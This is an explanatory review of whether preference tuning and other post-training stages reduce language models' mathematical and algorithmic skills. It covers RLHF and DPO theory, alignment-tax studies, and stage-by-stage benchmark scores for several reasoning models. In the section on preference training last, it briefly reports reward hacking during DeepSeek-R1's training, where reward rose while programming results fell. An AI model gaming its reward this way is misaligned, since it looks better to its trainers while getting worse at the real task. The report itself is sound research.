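# Does preference tuning cost reasoning models their algorithmic skills?

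## What is trained after pretraining, and what might be lost

A large language model acquires its skills over several rounds of training. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest round, the model learns to predict text. A model with only this training is called a base model. All later training is called post-training. In it, developers teach the model to answer questions, write in ways people like, refuse some requests and work through problems step by step. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so it can also damage abilities the model already had. Researchers have looked for such damage particularly in exact, quantitative work, and have disagreed about which kind of training causes it.

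Qwen (2025), the model-building team at Alibaba, reported a small drop in one mathematics score during the training of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models (models that write a long chain of working before they answer). Over the last two stages of post-training, the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 86.8 to 93.8 on Arena-Hard, a test of how well answers suit human preferences, and fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The AIME has thirty questions, so the drop amounts to less than one question. Those two stages combined training on human preferences with practice in following formats, calling software tools and answering without any working, so we can't tell from these scores whether preference training caused the drop.

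### The stages and their signals

Pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), by raising the probability of the token that actually comes next. Qwen used about 36 trillion tokens and raised the share of science, code and reasoning text in the second of three phases. A modern base model therefore already has some mathematical ability before any later training. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen's 32-billion-parameter base model solved 93.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

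Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the training signal from pretraining but changes the text, so the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labelers to fine-tune InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. For a reasoning model, the examples are long worked solutions. The Qwen team removed solutions with a wrong final answer, obvious guesswork or heavy repetition, and kept the set small so that the reinforcement learning that followed had more room to improve the model.

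Preference tuning trains on comparisons instead of examples. Labelers see several answers to one prompt and mark which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network called the reward model learns from these judgments to give each answer a numerical reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adopts a common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. An answer whose reward is one point higher is then preferred about 73% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts without human labels, with the reward model scoring the answers. Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the comparisons themselves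 and needs no separate reward model. Neither method checks calculations, so a correct sum is rewarded only to the extent that labelers notice it is correct and care.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's work by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests. The reward is typically 1 or 0. Qwen collected only 3,995 problems with verifiers for this stage, and its largest model's AIME score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps.

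RLVR does not have to come last. Qwen ran it before the preference tuning and finished with reinforcement learning on more than twenty kinds of task. Some rewards in that final stage came from fixed rules, some from a model that compared the answer with a reference answer, and some from a reward model trained on human preferences. Developers can do safety training by SFT or by preference tuning, and it differs only in its data, which uses prompts that ask for something harmful. One stage can therefore combine preference tuning, safety training and practice on general tasks. If a model loses a skill after such a stage, researchers can't tell which part caused the loss unless they train the parts separately.

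### Reward with a price on change

RLHF looks for the model that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set D, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer to that prompt. The reward is r(x,y), and 𝔼 is an average. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the reference model.

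*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that without a KL penalty, training drives the model to put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues add a practical reason for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the trained model's answers similar to them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that RLVR can use the same objective with a different source for the reward r.

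The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

π\* multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that π\* maximizes the objective. For any one prompt, the objective equals −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise.

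A hypothetical example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference model answers a sum with a terse correct reply 70% of the time and a friendly wrong one 30% of the time, and the reward model scores the friendly reply one point higher. With β = 1, the probability of the wrong reply rises to about 54%, and with β = 0.1 it rises above 99.9%. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) mainly considers a setting where a program scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. In that setting, with β = 1, the probability of the correct reply rises from 70% to about 86%.

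The formula also treats each prompt separately. For prompts where all answers earn the same reward, the optimal model behaves exactly like the reference model, so in theory rewarding warm conversation does not affect long addition. Real training does not guarantee this, because one set of weights serves all prompts, the algorithms in use only approximate the objective, and the penalty covers only prompts in D. If D contains no arithmetic, nothing in the objective directly preserves the model's arithmetic. The model can therefore lose skill either because the reward favors worse calculation or because training on unrelated prompts changes how it calculates.

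### Algorithmic skill and its scores

An algorithmic skill is the ability to carry out an exact procedure, such as arithmetic, sorting, search or sampling from a stated distribution. *AlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, distinguishes this procedural reasoning from the deductive reasoning that mathematics mostly requires, and argues that training on mathematics benchmarks alone does not produce it. The AIME therefore measures algorithmic skill only indirectly. Its problems involve plenty of calculation, but a model can fail one because it didn't find the idea needed to solve it.

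Long addition is the simplest example. A program generates two numbers of, for example, twenty digits, extracts the model's answer and compares it with the true sum. *BeyondBench* (2025), a test suite, uses this structure for 44 tasks, each with a problem generator, a parser for the model's reply and a verifier. Generating new problems makes it hard for a model to succeed with memorized answers.

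In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N disks of different sizes from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. A checker can replay the model's list of moves and fail the attempt at the first illegal one, so the score depends heavily on the number of moves. With the same 99% accuracy on each move, and independent errors, a model completes five disks (31 moves) in about 73% of attempts but nine disks (511 moves) in fewer than 1%.

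Drawing a uniform random integer is different in kind, because no single answer is right or wrong. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and sampled until they had 1,500 valid replies from each. They then measured the distance from uniform with the chi-squared statistic. In its standard form, which *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses for discrete sampling, it is

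$$\chi^{2}=\sum_{j}\frac{(O_j-E_j)^{2}}{E_j},$$

where O_j is the number of times integer j came up and E_j the number expected, here 1,500/11 or about 136. By this formula a fair source averages about 10, and a model that always replied "7" would score 15,000. The replies have to come from separate calls. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a test of 11 models on 15 distributions, points out that a list written in one response cannot show whether a model can draw independently, since it can balance each number against those already on the page.

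For tasks with a right answer, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model tries ten problems four times each, and its first answer is right on five problems while at least one of its four answers is right on eight, then pass@1 is 50% in this small sample and pass@4 is 80%. A problem that the model solves on one try in ten adds little to pass@1, but 64 independent tries will almost certainly include a success. Training can therefore make a model more reliable without increasing the share of problems it solves in many tries. When Qwen applied reinforcement learning to an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger one's answers, average accuracy on the AIME rose from 55.0 to 67.6 while pass@64 stayed at 90.0.

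### Gone, hidden or mis-scored

People who say that a model has "lost" a skill may mean that its weights no longer support the procedure, so no prompt or reasonable number of samples will produce it.

An ability that seems lost may instead be hidden, meaning that it remains in the model but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and the methods include better prompts, worked examples, more samples and brief training. Base models have hidden abilities too. Ouyang and colleagues observed that GPT-3, from which they made InstructGPT, could summarize code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT did. If a tuned model scores lower than before on pass@1 but just as high on pass@64, it probably still has the skill, unless the problems are easy to guess.

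Alternatively, the score may have fallen because of format or length. A parser may miss a correct answer in an unexpected place, or the reply may reach a length limit. Such effects can be large. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that formatting changes moved the score on Lambada, a word-prediction test, much more than the prompt they had written to make the model behave well.

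A dispute over the Tower of Hanoi shows how hard it can be to tell a lost skill from other causes of failure. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of attempts at eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the failure to the demand for an exhaustive list of moves. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several leading models of the time succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. But in the original study, R1 failed one disk sooner with random sampling switched off, so chance errors in a long list were not the main cause, and models also collapsed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The programming test was preliminary, and it changed the task. It shows that the models had not lost the algorithm,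 but not whether they could execute it, because the recursive solution is a textbook exercise that a model may be able to write down without being able to carry out.

### The tax as a difference

That dispute doesn't bear on whether post-training did any harm, because neither side compared R1 with an earlier version of itself. An alignment tax is the difference between two versions of one model, with and without the training that makes it behave as people want, and a gain counts as a negative tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT work, says there is a performance tax on a capability if the unaligned model reaches performance Z and the more aligned one reaches only Z′, below Z. Leike also proposed measuring the tax in computation. If the aligned model needs the better of two attempts at every task to get back to Z, the tax is 100%.

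*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss as the reference model's average score on a set of benchmarks minus the tuned model's. After DPO on a full set of harmlessness comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell 5.42 points, from 76.86 to 71.44, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell 1.49, from 81.52 to 80.03. Since the data concerned harmful requests, this is close to a safety tax, the part of the alignment tax that comes from training a model to refuse or handle such requests. Both models had already been through their makers' post-training, so the figures measure the loss from one more round and don't measure the difference from the base model. The benchmarks were also general ones, and only one of the five tested mathematics.

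A low score alone doesn't show that post-training weakened a skill, because the base model may have lacked the skill or had it only in part. West and Potts compared one base model, Llama 3.1, with four post-trained versions of it. The tuned models strongly favored the number 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. If West and Potts had tested only the tuned models, they would have attributed the whole bias to post-training.

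Even a clean comparison of a model before and after preference tuning cannot distinguish damage caused by training on preferences from damage that any further training would have caused. To separate them, an experimenter needs a control model that starts from the same weights and trains for as long on neutral data.

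## How the alignment tax was first measured, 2021 to 2024

The first studies of the alignment tax, which had no such control model, compared a language model's benchmark scores before and after researchers prompted or trained it to behave as people want. Most of the benchmarks tested reading, translation or general knowledge, and some tested programming. The studies disagreed about the size of the tax and even whether scores fell.

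### A prompt in place of training

In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic measured the alignment tax without any preference tuning. They wrote a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and put it before each test question. They compared scores with and without the prompt for models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The programming test HumanEval gives a model the first lines of a Python function and a description of its purpose, then runs the completed function against tests. On HumanEval and a second programming test, QuixBugs, the prompt made small models clearly worse and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better. On the word-prediction test Lambada, it slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes.

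Askell and colleagues also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, a method they call context distillation. The model learns to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original model gives with it. This too caused a small drop in performance on Lambada. They thought the long prompt probably confused the small models, and they warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more. Developers soon moved from prompts to training on human preferences, and within four months OpenAI had reported much larger drops.

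### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with several versions of InstructGPT. The table gives scores for the largest, 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. In SQuADv2 the model answers questions about a passage, and in DROP those questions require counting, comparing or calculating with numbers in the passage. Both use F1, a measure of how closely the reply matches the expected answer. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

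| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF lowered all four scores, and the translation score fell by a third. Some other benchmark scores stayed about the same or improved. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 71.1%.

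DROP comes closest to testing algorithmic skill, and its scores depend heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.53 and the SFT model only 15.79, so learning to imitate labelers' answers was enough to cause most of the loss. With examples, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3, so it still had the skill but needed examples to show it. The RLHF model scored 13.08 without examples and stayed well below GPT-3 with them, so it is less likely that its ability was merely hidden. The SFT and RLHF scores aren't an exact before-and-after comparison, because RLHF started from a variant of the SFT model that had also trained on some pretraining text.

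Answer style may explain part of the loss. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and a model gives it in a twelve-word sentence, the answer is right, but the usual word-overlap F1 is only 0.4. Worked examples show the model the short form, so style is a better explanation for the losses without examples than for those in the table.

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining into the reinforcement learning. They called the method PPO-ptx, after proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. It maximizes

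$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The first term is the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty. The second rewards the model for assigning high probability to z, a text drawn from GPT-3's pretraining data. At each step the program computes a gradient for each term (the direction in which to change the weights), multiplies the pretraining gradient by γ = 27.8, and adds the two. The team used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated during reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. The scores on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag recovered fully, and those on DROP and translation regained about three-quarters of what they had lost. Labelers liked the answers about as much as before.

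A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. When the team raised β to 100 times its normal value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward fell sharply and scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not recover. This is probably because the penalty applies only on the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. In a sample that labelers sorted by type, only 2.6% of prompts asked for an answer from a supplied text. Pretraining data covers far more kinds of text.

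PPO-ptx requires the original pretraining data, which developers often keep private, so later researchers working with other companies' models looked for remedies that didn't need it.

### The argument for a negative tax

A month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that large models gained from RLHF. The team, also at Anthropic, trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of two. The training therefore combined preference tuning with safety training.

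Bai and colleagues reported "severe 'alignment taxes'" in their small models on a set of question-answering and language benchmarks. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models outperformed their base models when the prompt contained no worked examples and matched them when it did. The paper says that, for large models, the answer to whether alignment training harms capabilities "seems to be an almost-categorical no".

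They also ran RLHF on models that had already trained on Python code, using conversations that contained almost no code. HumanEval scores fell for small models and rose for large ones. They then compared the largest model with and without RLHF, measuring pass@k at seven values of k from 1 to 100 and using the best of ten sampling settings for each version at each k. The RLHF version scored higher at every k, which suggests that RLHF did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

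Ouyang and colleagues had worried that an alignment tax would encourage people to use unaligned but more capable models. If the tax is negative, developers have a commercial reason to align their models, and Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training.

RLHF seems to have made existing abilities easier to use, much as a good prompt does. In the paper's own data, a base code model with a suitable prompt did slightly better on HumanEval than the RLHF model, and the gain on the language benchmarks disappeared once the prompt included examples. The gains are valuable to users, but they don't show that the model learned to program better.

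Size alone doesn't explain which models show an alignment tax either. InstructGPT's largest model had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's, yet its scores fell more than those of its smaller versions. With worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter version's scores by 10.75 points on SQuADv2 and 3.82 on DROP, and the 175-billion-parameter version's by 17.80 and 7.49. The two teams' results differed even on HellaSwag, where OpenAI's largest model lost accuracy under plain RLHF and Anthropic's gained. Safety training can't explain the difference, since according to Bai and colleagues the InstructGPT team did none. The two teams differed in training data, in method and in most of their benchmarks. Bai and colleagues also point out that their human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made the data better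 suited to large models.

More recent results also suggest that model size alone doesn't determine how many points a model loses. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model of almost equal size, and the Llama model lost over three times as many points.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) extended the comparison to a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of school and professional exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF did not significantly change it. The standard prompt for these questions contained worked examples with explanations, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. A base model needs that kind of help to perform to its ability. The RLHF included extra prompts and rewards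 for refusing harmful requests, so the comparison measures the combined effect of preference tuning and safety training.

An average over so many subjects can hide a loss in one of them. GPT-4 was also still weak at competition mathematics. On the AMC 10, a contest with 25 five-choice questions, the released model scored 30 out of 150, the average score for blind guessing. Two years later, Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model scored above 80% on the AIME, a harder contest that students qualify for through the AMC. Current models have much more of this skill to lose, so the GPT-4 result is weak evidence about them.

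OpenAI found a clear loss in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's matched much less well. A probable cause is that RLHF concentrates probability on fewer answers.

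This change did not show up in the exam average, because an exam counts only the chosen letter. A tax can therefore leave accuracy unchanged and still matter for any task that uses the model's probabilities. Calibration also varies widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence.

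### Averaging the weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the tax throughout training and compared many ways to reduce it. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public, on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran RLHF on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each of the ten rounds of their main RLHF method, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers.

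As the reward rose, scores on SQuAD, DROP and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues plot these changes but give no table of the losses. Their baseline was the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the curves leave out any loss from that stage. In InstructGPT, that earlier loss had been large on DROP when the prompt contained no examples.

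The remedy that worked best was also one of the simplest. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,$$

with α between 0 and 1. A weight that RLHF moved from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.52 when α = 0.2. The averaging needs no further training, and a developer can try several values of α afterwards. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2, which in this formula stays much closer to the model before RLHF. They report that this value reduced the tax without hurting alignment performance.

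"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" compared averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF with stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and training the model to keep its old outputs. All of these methods reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. At nearly every level of reward, averaging preserved more of the benchmark scores than the other methods did. It also did better than a stronger KL penalty, which agrees with the InstructGPT result.

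Mixing in pretraining data, as in PPO-ptx, did worse than averaging on common-sense questions and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. It did better on reading comprehension, the group that includes DROP, which is the only benchmark here that involves much calculation. Averaging may therefore not have been the best choice for DROP.

Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a simplified mathematical model. Two networks that do similar tasks may rely on different features of the input. Their average can use both sets of features, which are less likely to fail at the same time. In the model, averaging brings no gain if the tasks have nothing in common. Lin and colleagues argue that the early layers of a network serve many tasks at once. When they averaged only the first eight of 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved.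 It is an open question how much the tasks of polite conversation and long addition have in common.

A refined version of the method uses a separate α for each third of the layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, it raised the reading comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93 and the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. The model's win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, also rose from 8.10% to 9.32%. The gains are modest, and according to the paper, some of the tax remains.

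Since then, some researchers have started from models that have already been through a round of alignment. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) describes the alignment tax as forgetting in that first round, but studies later rounds on models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It looks for conflicts between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and sets pretrained knowledge aside. A small loss in such a study does not mean that the model has lost little since pretraining.

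### Exact procedures and long answers

None of these studies tested whether a model could add long numbers, sort a list or sample from a stated distribution. HumanEval tests writing programs rather than executing them. DROP mixes arithmetic with reading, so a lower score doesn't show which of the two got worse.

The studies also predate reasoning models or left them out, and some of their tests allowed only short answers. Ouyang and colleagues cut each reply off at the first line break, and Lin and colleagues limited replies to 196 tokens in their tests. Errors compound over many steps in tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi, so tests with short answers can miss a loss of accuracy that would ruin a long calculation. If accuracy per step fell from 99.9% to 99.5%, a one-step test would barely detect it, but the chance of completing 500 steps would drop from about 61% to 8%. The early results could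 also overstate the loss, because a model that writes out and checks its work might recover from errors that would spoil a short answer.

InstructGPT's SFT scores show that imitation alone can lower a benchmark score. Scores fell further under RLHF, but without a control model it is unclear how much of that drop came from the preferences themselves.

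## What later training stages did to reasoning models

Several developers of reasoning models have tested their models between training stages and published the scores, including on tests that can take thousands of tokens of reasoning. These scores show the stage at which a model got worse at mathematics or programming, and therefore what it was training on at the time.

### Qwen3-32B, stage by stage

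Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME fell over two training stages, and Qwen tested the model after each one. The scores below are for thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. LiveCodeBench has competitive programming problems, GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, and IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

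| Benchmark | After Reasoning RL | After Thinking Mode Fusion | After General RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

Reasoning RL was RLVR, mainly on mathematics and code. Thinking Mode Fusion used SFT to teach the model to answer without reasoning first when the user asks for that. Qwen also included some examples with reasoning, filtered from the model's own answers to problems from an earlier stage, so that the new training would not harm the model's reasoning. The examples without reasoning covered translation, creative writing and role-playing as well as mathematics and code. General RL, the final stage, covered more than 20 kinds of task and used preference rewards for some of them.

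The Qwen team conjectured that training on this broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialized ability to handle complex problems. They accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

Of the 2.4 points lost on the AIME, 1.9 were lost during Thinking Mode Fusion, which used no preference rewards, so the timing does not point to preference tuning. The loss on LiveCodeBench was more even, with 1.2 points in Thinking Mode Fusion and 1.5 in General RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), SFT alone lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged.

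Chance could also explain part of the AIME drop. Qwen averaged its score over 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems, or 1,920 in total, so a drop of 2.4 points means about 46 fewer correct attempts. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is at most about 1.2 points. The full drop is about twice that, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain all of it, but could easily explain the 0.5 points lost in General RL. Thirty problems are also a small sample of mathematics. A lower success rate on two or three of them could produce the whole drop, and another year's contest might not show it.

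Two other results from Qwen are evidence against a general loss of mathematical skill. When the 32-billion-parameter model answered without reasoning first, General RL raised its AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0. The 235-billion-parameter model scored 85.1 at the end of Reasoning RL and 85.7 on release, after the same two later stages. The 85.1 comes from a check during training, which may have used different settings, but the comparison shows no sign of a loss.

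Qwen's conjecture remains untested because the team did not report a run of General RL without the preference rewards, or one with mathematics alone.

### Two models instead of one

In July 2025 Alibaba stopped combining the two modes in its largest Qwen3 model and released a thinking version and a separate instruct version, which answers without long working. The new thinking model was much better at programming. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its own reasoning models, gives scores for it and for the original model in thinking mode. On LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025, the original scored 67.3 and the new model 78.7. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder test, their scores on easy problems from the second quarter of 2025 were 52.3 and 77.6.

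These gains don't establish how much the combined model had lost by learning both modes. The new model came out about three months later, and further training, longer reasoning or newer contest problems in its data could also explain its scores. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, since Alibaba did not release a matching thinking model without it.

Two of NVIDIA's own 8-billion-parameter models give a better test of the combination. NVIDIA trained both on the same examples with working, and gave one of them additional examples without working so that it learned both modes. After SFT, the thinking-only model scored 71.6 on the 2025 AIME and the combined model scored 72.8. After all the reinforcement learning, they scored 81.4 and 80.1 on the AIME, and 71.4 and 71.1 on LiveCodeBench. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models' training in following instructions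 differed somewhat. Still, learning both modes lowered scores little, if at all, at this size, and most of the gain in Alibaba's new model probably came from something else.

### Preference training first

*Nemotron-Cascade* applies preference rewards at the start of reinforcement learning, rather than at the end as Qwen3 did. After SFT, the team ran RLHF and then four more stages of reinforcement learning, on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter thinking-only model across these stages.

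| After training stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.6 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| RLHF | 75.1 | 67.3 | 89.9 | 45.5 |
| Instructions | 72.3 | 65.9 | 86.3 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 80.2 | 68.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Programming | 81.8 | 71.0 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| Software repair | 81.4 | 71.4 | 85.8 | 83.7 |

RLHF raised both reasoning scores, although the team had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts. The model solved about 48 more of the 454 LiveCodeBench problems, far more than chance would explain, but only about one more AIME problem. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 9.2 points on LiveCodeBench and only 0.7 on the 2025 AIME.

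*Nemotron-Cascade* attributes the gain mainly to RLHF reducing repetition and padding. During RLHF, the model could write at most 12,000 tokens per response. The reward model was normally given only the final answer, without the working. If the model ran out of room before reaching a final answer, the reward model scored the unfinished text, usually low. Training therefore favored working short enough to leave room for an answer. Small and medium-sized models fresh from SFT had failed to finish 15–20% of their AIME responses within 32,000 tokens. Part of the gain may come from finishing more responses, although the benchmark tests allowed 64,000 tokens.

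The benefit also depended on how the team ran RLHF. In early experiments, leaving mathematics prompts in the data lowered the score on the 2025 AIME by 2%, and the team warns that a reward model judges mathematics answers less reliably than a program does. When the team applied RLHF to an older 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was about 3% higher with a 72-billion-parameter reward model than with a 7-billion-parameter one. Small reward models tended to score the style of an answer more than its overall quality. These experiments support the idea that preference tuning harms calculation when the reward does not track correctness.

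The largest loss in the table is on IFEval, where RLHF lowered the score by 20.8 points. IFEval demands exactness, such as keeping within a 300-word limit, though it doesn't test algorithmic skill. According to the report, the score fell because the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval and the reward model encouraged qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. The next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying such instructions, more than restored the IFEval score but lowered the AIME score by 2.8 points. In Qwen3, where General RL rewarded instruction following directly, the IFEval score kept rising.

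### Preference training last

In R1's second and final round of reinforcement learning, which combined reasoning problems with general requests, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It had found that longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. That decline is more direct evidence that preference tuning can harm reasoning than anything in Qwen's table, although DeepSeek stopped early enough to limit the effect in the released model.

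Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, measured the effect of a late preference stage separately from other training. They trained a 106-billion-parameter base model at Amazon in eight stages, ending with RLHF. In that last stage, the model answered 75,815 prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a public 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on its creative-writing prompts. The model's score stayed at 90.0 on the 2025 AIME and fell from 85.0 to 83.75 on the 2024 AIME, a drop equivalent to less than half a problem. The stage also included some safety training, since some of the prompts invite harmful replies.

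Other prompts gave worse results with the same reward model. Before Chang and colleagues removed defective entries from the data, training on it noticeably degraded programming and instruction following. With prompts from HelpSteer3, another public preference dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team attributes this to the reward model's inability to score these more complex prompts reliably. The report gives no figures for these failed runs, but they suggest that the same method of preference tuning can either barely affect other skills or harm them, depending on the prompts.

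The Amazon results also show how much AIME scores can change without preference training. An earlier RLVR stage for reasoning raised GPQA-Diamond from 68.2 to 73.5 but lowered the 2025 AIME from 90.8 to 88.0 and the 2026 AIME from 90.0 to 87.4. Both drops are larger than Qwen3's, and Chang and colleagues dismiss them as less than one problem each. The finished model scored 90.0 and 88.3 in two evaluations on the 2025 AIME. If two evaluations of the same model can differ by 1.7 points, a 1.9-point drop after a training stage is weak evidence of harm.

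### Losses from other stages

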